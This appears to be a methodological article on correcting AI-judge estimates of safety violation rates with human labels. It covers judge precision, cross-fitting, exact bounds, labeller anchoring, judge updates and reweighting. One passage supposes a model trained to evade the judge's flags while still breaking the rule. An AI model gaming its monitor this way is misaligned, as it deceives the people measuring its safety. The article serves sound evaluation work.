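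For a yes-or-no judge, the share of labels saved is ρ² = λJ, where λ is the violation rate among flagged responses minus the rate among passed ones, and J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Since λ cannot exceed the judge's precision and J cannot exceed 1, a judge that does better than chance saves a smaller share of the labels than its precision, unless it is perfect. For model A, the saving is 0.374 × 0.70, or 26%.

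The limit often applies to safety judges because violations are rare, and a judge's precision falls as violations become rarer. A judge with a sensitivity of 75% needs a specificity above 96.9% to avoid the limit when the true rate is 4%. It needs more than 99.2% at a true rate of 1%, and more than 99.9% at 0.1%. If model A's judge had a specificity of 99%, about three quarters of its flags would be correct and using it would save 55% of the labels.

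In safety tests, b measures how well a model behaves rather than how capable it is, so a very capable judge can still meet the condition if the model it is judging almost never breaks the rule. Dorner and colleagues interpret the condition in terms of capability, which doesn't suit safety tests. They are mainly concerned with new models that are better at a task than the judge, such as a model that answers exam questions more accurately than the judge can mark them.

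Escaping the limit doesn't guarantee a large saving either. In Chang and colleagues' second audit of the WildGuard judge, 52.8% of flags were correct, just above one half, but the published figures imply a saving of only about 31%. Agreement rates are even less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that an unbiased judge can have any agreement rate from 50% to just under 100% and still save nothing. For example, a judge that flagged 4% of model A's responses at random would be unbiased and agree with people 92% of the time.

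Their experiments used MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. Yes-or-no judges could save more than half the labels only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts saved more labels, but still fewer than half for the strongest models. These judges date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones should be more accurate, but the theorem applies to them too.

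The limit assumes that people label a simple random sample. If the labels are instead divided in the best way between responses the judge flagged and responses it passed, 1,000 labels with model A's judge give about the same precision as 2,160 from a simple random sample. An evaluator with a mediocre judge can therefore gain more precision by choosing well which responses to label than by any adjustment afterwards.

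### Estimating the weight from a few labels

So far we have assumed that the evaluator knows the best λ. In practice the evaluator estimates it, usually from the same labels used for the correction. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this reuse biases the estimate and can make its interval too narrow.

The bias arises in the same way as with the estimated slope in the drug trial. If a sample happens to contain many flagged responses, the estimated covariance tends to be too large, so the evaluator subtracts too much. If the sample contains few flags, the estimated weight tends to be too small and the evaluator adds too little. Both errors push the estimate down when flags are uncommon. If the evaluator divides the sample covariance by the variance of the judge's scores in a very large pool, as in Mani and colleagues' definition, the bias for a yes-or-no judge is

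−(1 − 2p) λ / n.

For model A, this bias is only −0.03 percentage points with 1,000 labels. With 50 labels it is −0.6 points, so the estimate would average 3.4% instead of 4.0%.

Intervals become too narrow because the evaluator picks the λ that gives the smallest estimated variance in this sample of labels, then calculates the interval as if λ had been fixed in advance. An extreme case occurs when people and the judge agree on every response and at least one is a violation, which happens in about one in ten random samples of 30 responses from model A. The estimated slope is then exactly 1 and every residual is zero, so the evaluator reports the uncorrected 7.8%, with an interval calculated as if the judge were perfect.

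*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns about this case and suggests adding two invented responses to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly flags and one violation that it misses. This keeps the mean residual at zero but makes the interval much wider.

Mani and colleagues study a more general remedy, cross-fitting, which estimates the λ for each half of the labels from the other half. This removes the bias, but each λ is estimated from half as many labels. If labels and scores follow a normal distribution, cross-fitting beats human labels alone only when their correlation exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). The threshold is lower, 1/√(n − 2), when λ is estimated from all the labels.

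Model A's actual error rates give a minimum of 84 labels. The cross-fitting formula gives only 12 for model A's correlation of 0.51, because it assumes normally distributed data and rare violations are far from normal. Only 3% of model A's responses are violations that the judge flags, so half of a sample of 84 contains one or two of them on average, and the estimated covariance depends heavily on those few responses.

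For a yes-or-no judge, post-stratification by the judge's verdict is better. It is unbiased whenever the sample contains both flagged and passed responses, and the evaluator doesn't need to split the labels. The table shows each method's variance as a multiple of the variance from human labels alone, for model A's population and a very large pool.

| Human labels | Cross-fitted λ | Post-stratification |
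|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

With 50 labels, using the judge with cross-fitting makes the estimate worse than not using it, while post-stratification achieves nearly half of the possible gain. The post-stratification figure excludes the 2% of samples that contain no flagged response.

Eyre and Madras also found that the tuned estimator can do worse than human labels alone when labels are scarce. Most earlier tests had used 200 or more labels, and few had used fewer than 50. They propose ridge regression, which replaces the slope with

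λ = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) + α],

where α is a positive number chosen by cross-validation. This pulls λ towards zero, so a chance pattern in a few labels has less effect. Shrinking λ does not in itself bias the violation rate. They point out that a widely used software package has a similar effect by accident, because it restricts λ to between 0 and 1 and slightly underestimates the covariance.

### A large simulation study and its limits

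Arawjo built a software package, evalstats, that uses another form of shrinkage. It resamples the labels 800 times and calculates τ, the share of resamples in which λ is at least 0.5. The weight it uses is

w λ + (1 − w) τ, with w = n / (n + 20).

With few labels, the weight moves towards 1 if the resamples consistently favour the judge and towards 0 otherwise. With 1,000 labels, w is 0.98, so the shrinkage has little effect. The software also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in λ.

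Arawjo tested this approach in about 3.68 million simulated trials of nine common statistical tests, using judges with various combinations of bias and random error. The groups never truly differed, so a test at the 5% level should find a difference in 5% of trials. Tests on the uncorrected scores found one in 15% to 17% of trials on average, depending on the test, compared with 4.4% to 5.3% for the corrected tests. The highest rate for a corrected test in any single scenario was 12.5%, which is not far above what chance would produce with over 2,000 scenarios per test and 200 trials of each.

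An example with real essays gave a similar result. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics and found no clear difference between the topics (p = 0.47). The average score from six AI judges agreed well with the raters (κ = 0.66), yet the judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Correcting the scores with 30 human labels per topic made the difference non-significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random draws of those labels, and 5.0% of them gave a false positive.

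The software requires at least 15 human labels to correct a judge, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition. These minimums are too low for rare violations. The 3.68 million trials used continuous scores and 1-to-5 ratings. Further tests covered yes-or-no outcomes, but the standard setting gave them a standard deviation of 0.5, so about half the outcomes were positive. A random sample of 15 responses from model A would contain no violations 54% of the time, and a sample of 30 would contain none 29% of the time. When a sample contains no violations, the corrected estimate would usually be zero, with no useful measure of its uncertainty.

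Arawjo's other rule of thumb, which applies better here, is that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when ρ² is below 0.2. At 0.4, using the judge is roughly equivalent to having one and a half times as many labels. Model A's judge falls between the two thresholds.

### When people find no violations

Suppose the judge flags 7.8% of the responses from another model, D. People label 300 flagged responses and find 115 violations (38.3%). They also label 700 passed responses and find none. The estimated violation rate is 7.8% × 38.3%, or 3.0%.

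The usual normal-theory interval for the violation rate among passed responses is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If none of the 700 labelled responses is a violation, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Bootstrapping gives the same interval, because every resample also contains no violations.

An exact bound asks how high the true rate could be before a result this low became implausible. If a fraction q of passed responses are violations, the chance of finding none in 700 is (1 − q)^700. Setting this to 5% gives

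q = 1 − 0.05^(1/700) = 0.43%.

This is the one-sided 95% upper bound, and dividing 3 by the number of labels gives almost the same answer. Passed responses make up 92.2% of the total, so missed violations could add as much as 0.39 percentage points to model D's overall rate. If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of 10,000 responses, the bound is 37 missed violations, or 0.37 points.

Arawjo's simulations show that the normal interval can perform badly on small samples. The simulations used true rates from 2% to 98%, with only human labels and at most 100 items.

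| 95% interval | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Bootstrap (percentile) | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |

The lowest figures probably come from samples of about ten items with a true rate of 2% or 98%, where most samples contain only one kind of outcome and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that is compatible with the observed count, using that rate's own standard error. Arawjo recommends it because it is narrower than the exact interval and has close to 95% coverage on average. The exact interval is safer for claiming that a rate is below a limit, because its coverage never falls below the stated level.

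To get an upper bound for model D's overall rate, the evaluator can calculate a 97.5% exact upper bound in each group and add them, weighted by the group's share. The bounds are 44.1% for flagged responses and 0.53% for passed ones, so the total is

7.8% × 44.1% + 92.2% × 0.53% = 3.9%.

Each bound fails at most 2.5% of the time, so the total fails at most 5% of the time. The normal formula gives an upper bound of 3.4% because it assumes the passed responses contain no violations. The stratified bound is somewhat conservative because it assumes both groups are at their limits at once.

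A judge does little to reduce the number of labels needed to show that a violation rate is very low. Without a judge, an evaluator must label 2,995 randomly chosen responses and find no violations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. If a judge flags 7.8% of responses, the evaluator must still label about 2,760 of the other 92.2%, chosen at random, and find no violations just to show that those the judge missed add less than 0.1 percentage points to the rate.

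### Several responses to the same prompt

These calculations treat responses as independent, but evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt. A model that breaks the rule once on a prompt is more likely to break it again on the same prompt. Gray Swan's agent tests, for example, run each variant of a scenario five times, and five runs of one variant provide less information about agents in general than single runs of five different variants.

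When the evaluator wants the rate in a fixed set of responses, choosing individual responses at random for labelling keeps the earlier standard errors correct, however similar the responses are. To estimate the rate in a wider population of prompts, the evaluator has to allow for having seen only some of them.

Suppose the 10,000 responses consist of ten for each of 1,000 prompts, and the correlation between the human labels of two responses to the same prompt is 0.5. With m responses per prompt, the variance from sampling prompts is larger by a factor of

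1 + (m − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

With 1,000 randomly chosen labels, the standard error of the tuned estimator for model A then rises from 0.54 to 0.68 points. The extra uncertainty comes from the number of prompts, so more labels would not remove it.

Labelling whole prompts makes clustering a problem even in a fixed set. If people read all ten responses to each of 100 prompts, and the tuned residuals (Y − λf) have a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt, the same formula gives a factor of 3.7, so the 1,000 labels give about as much precision as 270 spread at random. An evaluator who has labelled whole prompts should average the residuals within each prompt and calculate the standard error from those 100 averages.

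When two models answer the same prompts, having people label both responses to each selected prompt can often make the comparison more precise. The prompt is again the unit, so the interval should be based on the difference between the models on each prompt. For this reason, Arawjo's paired tests require labels for the same items in every condition.

Clustering has its largest effect when people find no violations. Suppose the 700 clean responses from model D had come from only 70 prompts, with ten responses each. If the model always or never breaks the rule on a given prompt, those responses provide 70 independent observations, and the upper bound on the violation rate among passed responses rises from 0.43% to 4.2%.

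## Errors in the human labels and changes after labelling

All the intervals so far treat the human label as the correct verdict. Papers on PPI call such labels the "gold standard", and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* includes people's ratings of toxicity and helpfulness among its examples. But people misread responses and misapply rules, and the correction carries their mistakes into the estimate in full.

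Write Y_i for the correct verdict on response i and H_i for the label a person actually gives it. The difference estimator is then

(1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ D_i (H_i − f_i).

As before, averaging over the possible samples cancels the judge's scores and leaves

(1/N) Σ H_i = θ + (1/N) Σ (H_i − Y_i).

The estimate is centred on the rate people would assign if they read every response. Suppose labellers miss 25% of model A's 400 violations and wrongly mark 0.5% of its 9,600 other responses. They would label 348 of the 10,000 responses as violations, a rate of 3.5% when the true rate is 4%. A better judge or more labels of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 3.5%. In a comparison of two models, the labellers' bias cancels only if it is the same for both.

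### Rare violations are easy to miss

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of these cells on average.

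A majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate further. If each person has a chance c of catching a violation and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three catches it with probability c³ + 3c²(1 − c), which is less than c whenever c is below one half. With c = 40%, a majority vote of three people catches 35% of violations and a majority vote of seven catches 29%.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixes in images with known answers to give labellers feedback. When 20% of those also showed cancerous cells, yes-or-no votes from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous images. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. With the share at 20%, asking people for probabilities and recalibrating them against the known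 answers gave the lowest miss rate, about 9%, and a false alarm rate of about 3%.

In the experiment, those error rates would give an overall violation rate of 20.6%, close to the correct 20%. On model A's responses, the same error rates would give 6.5% instead of 4.0%, because false alarms among the 9,600 non-violating responses would far outnumber misses among the 400 violating ones. An evaluator who recalibrates labellers should therefore use known examples in which violations are about as rare as in the real set.

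Sampling more of the flagged responses may also help. In the earlier stratified sample, 12.3% of the responses labellers read were violations, compared with 4% in a simple random sample. The evaluator should shuffle the flagged and passed responses together so that labellers cannot tell which ones were flagged.

### When competent people disagree

Careful readers will disagree about some responses. Suppose all labellers would call 300 of a model's 10,000 responses violations and 9,500 acceptable, but 40% of them would call each of the remaining 200 a violation. The violation rate then depends on how the evaluator turns their opinions into a label.

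| Rule for the human label | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| One labeller, chosen at random | 3.8% |
| Majority of three | 3.7% |
| Majority of everyone who might be asked | 3.0% |
| Violation if anyone objects | 5.0% |

These are all valid quantities, but they differ, and a correction can only estimate the one the labels measure. Evaluators should choose the rule and panel size before labelling starts and use the same ones for every model.

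The choice also affects how good the judge looks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI labels with those of three human coders. Using the coders' majority verdict instead of their individual labels raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (a statistic similar to κ), by 0.08 on average. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) calls agreement between people the practical ceiling for a judge on subjective tasks, but averaging several people's scores removes some of their noise. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.3, a judge that always gave the average opinion of all possible raters would correlate at about 0.55 with one rater and 0.75 with the mean of three.

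### When labellers see the judge's verdict

Showing labellers the judge's verdict and asking them to confirm or correct it can undo the correction. Suppose that a labeller who would otherwise disagree with the judge gives way a fraction g of the time. The mean residual shrinks from θ − p to (1 − g)(θ − p), so the estimate is centred on

p + (1 − g)(θ − p) = θ + g(p − θ).

A fraction g of the judge's bias remains in the estimate. With g = 0.5, the estimate for model A averages 5.9% instead of the true 4.0%. For model B, which has the same true rate but more wrong flags, it averages 8.3%. Apparent agreement between people and the judge on model A also rises from 94.2% to 97.1%. The standard error with 1,000 labels falls from 0.71 to 0.51 points, so the confidence interval is narrower even though the estimate is worse.

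*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) gives the clearest recent measurement of this effect. In its experiment, 410 people assigned themes to quotations from community discussions, with five people labelling each quotation. A control group worked unaided, and other groups saw labels suggested by an AI model, either GPT-4 or Llama. The table gives the results for GPT-4 on 200 quotations about health and vaccination.

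| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's measured performance (F1, maximum 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover three ways of displaying the suggestions, including one that disclosed that they came from AI. If people who saw suggestions still chose every label they would have chosen unaided, they accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the labels they would otherwise have rejected. The suggestions also changed how common the themes appeared. The control group applied "Basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations, while people who saw suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions didn't save time.

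Labellers might resist wrong safety verdicts more often than wrong themes for quotations, because many safety verdicts are less subjective. But people also miss errors when there is a definite right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it cannot separate the effect of deference to the AI from the difficulty of the task.

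The study did randomise other features of the task. People made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value each time they rejected the AI's answer, and a bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. A safety evaluator who asks labellers for a written reason only when they overrule the judge would give them the same incentive to agree.

Other evidence suggests that the form of assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The analysis focused on 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. When the fact-checker was wrong, showing people its verdict and reasoning made them less accurate than working unaided. Accuracy was 64.0% when they saw only its search results and selected quotations, compared with 61.5% unaided. When the fact-checker was right, the search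 results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. In a later round with more practised raters, they no longer helped, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together reduced accuracy overall.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found little anchoring in a smaller comparison, in which two people labelled emotions in text, first with an AI's labels visible and then without them. Hiding the labels reduced agreement only slightly, but labelling took about 50% longer. With two annotators, and 40 passages in the first round, this is weak evidence that anchoring is harmless. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) also had the same people label text with and without AI suggestions, but found much higher agreement and a different distribution of labels when the suggestions were visible.

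### Blind labelling and adjudication

To prevent anchoring, labellers should not see the judge's verdict, one another's labels or the name of the model. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items, and the researchers clarified the guidelines where this exposed ambiguities. Five of the ten then labelled each item in the main set without seeing the others' labels.

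A less expensive version uses two labellers per response and sends disagreements to a third, the adjudicator. This works well when labellers make errors independently. If each person misses 20% of violations at random, the first two both miss 4% and disagree on another 32%. The adjudicator misses 20% of those disagreements, so the final miss rate is 4% + 6.4%, or 10.4%. If each person also wrongly marks 1% of non-violating responses as violations, the final rate of such errors is about 0.03%.

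Adjudication cannot fix mistakes that both labellers make. If they misunderstand the same clause of the policy, they agree and the adjudicator never sees the response. Discussion can produce one official label for a borderline case, but the case remains borderline. Showing the adjudicator the judge's verdict can also reintroduce anchoring. An AI adjudicator could be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that seven of eight AI judges gave lower scores when their instructions included details of an earlier evaluation.

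An evaluator can measure mistakes that the ordinary labellers share by having experts label a random part of the labelled subsample, including responses on which the ordinary labellers agreed. The mean difference between expert and ordinary labels is a second correction, which adjusts for errors in the ordinary labels as the first does for errors in the AI judge's. With the error rates in the first example and 200 expert labels out of 1,000, the second correction adds uncertainty with a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. The corrected estimate still includes the experts' own bias.

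Annotators can also refine their standards as they see more cases. Dietz warns of this "criteria drift" in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If annotators label all of model A's responses before model B's, the drift will look like a difference between the models. Labelling both models' responses in random order prevents this.

### When the labels no longer fit the judge

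Even perfect labels can fail to correct for the judge's bias if they also influence the judge, as in the earlier example. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a common practice in which people grade a test set independently and developers rewrite the judge's prompt until its grades agree well enough with the human ones. The proof then fails at the step that replaces D_i with n/N, because the scores f_i now depend on which sample was drawn.

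Cross-fitting repairs this when tuning is automatic. With 1,000 labels from model A's 10,000 responses, the evaluator would proceed as follows:

1. Divide the labels at random into five groups of 200.
2. Tune a version of the judge on four groups, which contain 800 labels.
3. Use that version to score the other 9,200 responses, and correct its mean score with the 200 labels it has not seen.
4. Combine the corrected rate for those 9,200 responses with the 800 known labels.
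5. Repeat this for each group and average the five results.

Each correction uses labels that could not have influenced the judge, so the estimate is exactly unbiased. Mozer points to a similar method called Cross-PPI. A person who rewrites the prompt after reading all 1,000 labels cannot easily redo the rewrite five times, each time ignoring what they learned from a different group of labels. In that case, the evaluator should finalise the prompt and then label a fresh random sample.

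A different problem arises if the company that provides the judge updates it between scoring the labelled responses and scoring the full set. The two terms of the estimator then contain different scores, f_i(old) and f_i(new), which no longer cancel. The estimate is centred on

θ + mean f(new) − mean f(old).

Suppose an update raises the judge's specificity on model A from 95% to 97%. The flagged share falls from 7.8% to 5.9%, but the evaluator still applies the old mean residual of −3.8 points. The reported rate therefore falls from 4.0% to 2.1%, making the estimate less accurate even though the judge has improved.

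This repair needs no new human labels, because the evaluator can run the updated judge on the labelled responses as well and recalculate the residuals. Evaluators can also safely use several versions of a judge in one dataset if each response keeps the same score in both terms and the choice of version does not depend on which responses people label. They should save every score and record the version that produced it.

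It is unclear how much updates usually change a judge. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that choices such as the prompt wording and the AI model could shift labels on business texts by 12 to 85 percentage points. These changes were deliberate, so routine updates may have smaller effects. Even so, an evaluator cannot assume that a residual measured before an update still applies afterwards.

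### When the model or the prompts change

Training a model to satisfy the judge can make old labels especially misleading. Suppose a developer trains model A to avoid the judge's flags, and the new version breaks the rule in ways the judge misses. Its true violation rate is still 4.0%, but the judge now catches only 25% of the violations instead of 75%. With specificity unchanged, the flagged share falls to 5.8%. Adding the old mean residual of −3.8 points gives 2.0%, which wrongly suggests that training halved the violation rate. Reusing the judge's old sensitivity and specificity would give 1.1%.

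The proof fails here because the new responses had no chance of being selected for the old labelled subsample. Labelling a random sample of the new model's responses fixes this, including those the judge passes, because they contain the extra missed violations.

Selecting a model by its judge score creates a similar problem, even without training. If a developer tests 20 versions and keeps the one with the fewest flags, that version probably has unusually many violations that the judge missed, or happened to do well on the test prompts. Human labels on a new random sample of its existing responses correct for the judge's errors and give a valid estimate of the rate for that set. To estimate the rate on future prompts, the developer also needs responses to new prompts, because it used the original test set to choose the version.

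Independent human labels on a random sample correct any biases that a language model judge shares with the model it evaluates, just as they correct other judge errors. Dietz argues that the possibility of shared biases makes such evaluations invalid, but it is only a good reason not to rely on uncorrected scores.

Old labels can also fail to give a valid estimate when the prompts change, even if the model and judge stay the same, because the proof covers only the set or population that the labelled responses came from. A direct fix is to draw prompts from the new population, collect the model's responses and have people label a random sample of them.

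### Labels gathered from the wrong sample

Sometimes an evaluator has judge scores for the population of interest but human labels only from a different one. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, including when raters are unrepresentative or drop out before finishing. Dropout can bias the estimate even when the responses were sampled at random. If labellers find 10 of the 40 violations in a sample of 1,000 too disturbing to label, but label everything else, the observed rate falls from 4.0% to 3.0%. Sending the skipped responses to other labellers would avoid this bias.

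When that isn't possible, their method estimates two things from the data. A prediction model estimates the label from the judge's score and the characteristics of the rater and response, while a weighting model estimates how under-represented each kind of case is. The estimator is

(mean prediction in the target population) + (weighted mean of label minus prediction in the labelled data).

This has the same form as the difference estimator, but the weights are estimated rather than known. In the earlier example, half of model A's responses are in English, and the mean residual is −2.4 points for those and −5.2 for the rest. If 90% of the labels are for English responses, the unweighted correction gives 5.1%. Weighting English labels by 0.5/0.9 and the others by 0.5/0.1 gives the correct 4.0%, provided that labelling within each language was as good as random.

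The method is called doubly robust because an accurate prediction model can make up for a poor weighting model, and vice versa. More precisely, the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√N. Cross-fitting keeps both models independent of the labels they correct. The method also assumes that similar raters would give similar content the same ratings in both populations. Weighting needs some labelled examples of every kind of case.

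Guerdan and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on DICES, a public set of conversations with AI systems that people had rated for safety. They deliberately made the labelled sample unrepresentative and created most of the judge scores by adding controlled errors to human ratings. Averaged over these tests, 95% intervals from PPI++ contained the true mean rating 1% of the time, and those from a newer version of PPI did so 40% of the time. The best doubly robust version, which estimated the weights directly, reached 86%, still short of the intended 95%. A version that estimated the components of the weights separately reached only 32%.

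### Estimating an effect with no new labels

Cadei, Demirel and colleagues (*Prediction-Powered Causal Inferences*, NeurIPS 2025) consider a new randomised experiment in which nobody labels the outcomes, so a predictor trained on a similar experiment has to supply them all. The analyst can't measure the predictor's errors without new labels, and so has to make assumptions about them.

They prove that the estimated effect is valid if the predictor is conditionally calibrated, which means that

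E[Y − g(X) | Z] = 0.

Here g(X) is the prediction from a recording or text X, and Z contains the treatment and any other variables the analysis must adjust for. In a simple randomised comparison of two models, Z is just the model, so the judge's mean residual must be zero for each model. If the evaluator needs only the difference between the models, the mean residual can be nonzero as long as it is equal for both.

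Cadei and colleagues tested their approach on a video experiment on ant behaviour. They trained a predictor on an earlier labelled experiment of their own, which had different treatments and lower-quality recordings. Ordinary training can produce a predictor that relies on features specific to the earlier experiment, so they reweighted the training data to discourage this. They report valid estimates for the new experiment without using its labels, which were available for checking the result.

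Their theory requires the correct label for a recording to be the same in both experiments. Two safety evaluations could meet this requirement by using the same rulebook, but that would not make the judge calibrated. People apply the same rule to models A and B, yet the judge's mean residual is −3.8 points on A and −8.6 on B.

An evaluator cannot check calibration directly without labels from the new experiment. They could test it by collecting labels for a random sample from each arm, but they could also use those labels to correct each arm's rate and would then no longer need to assume calibration.
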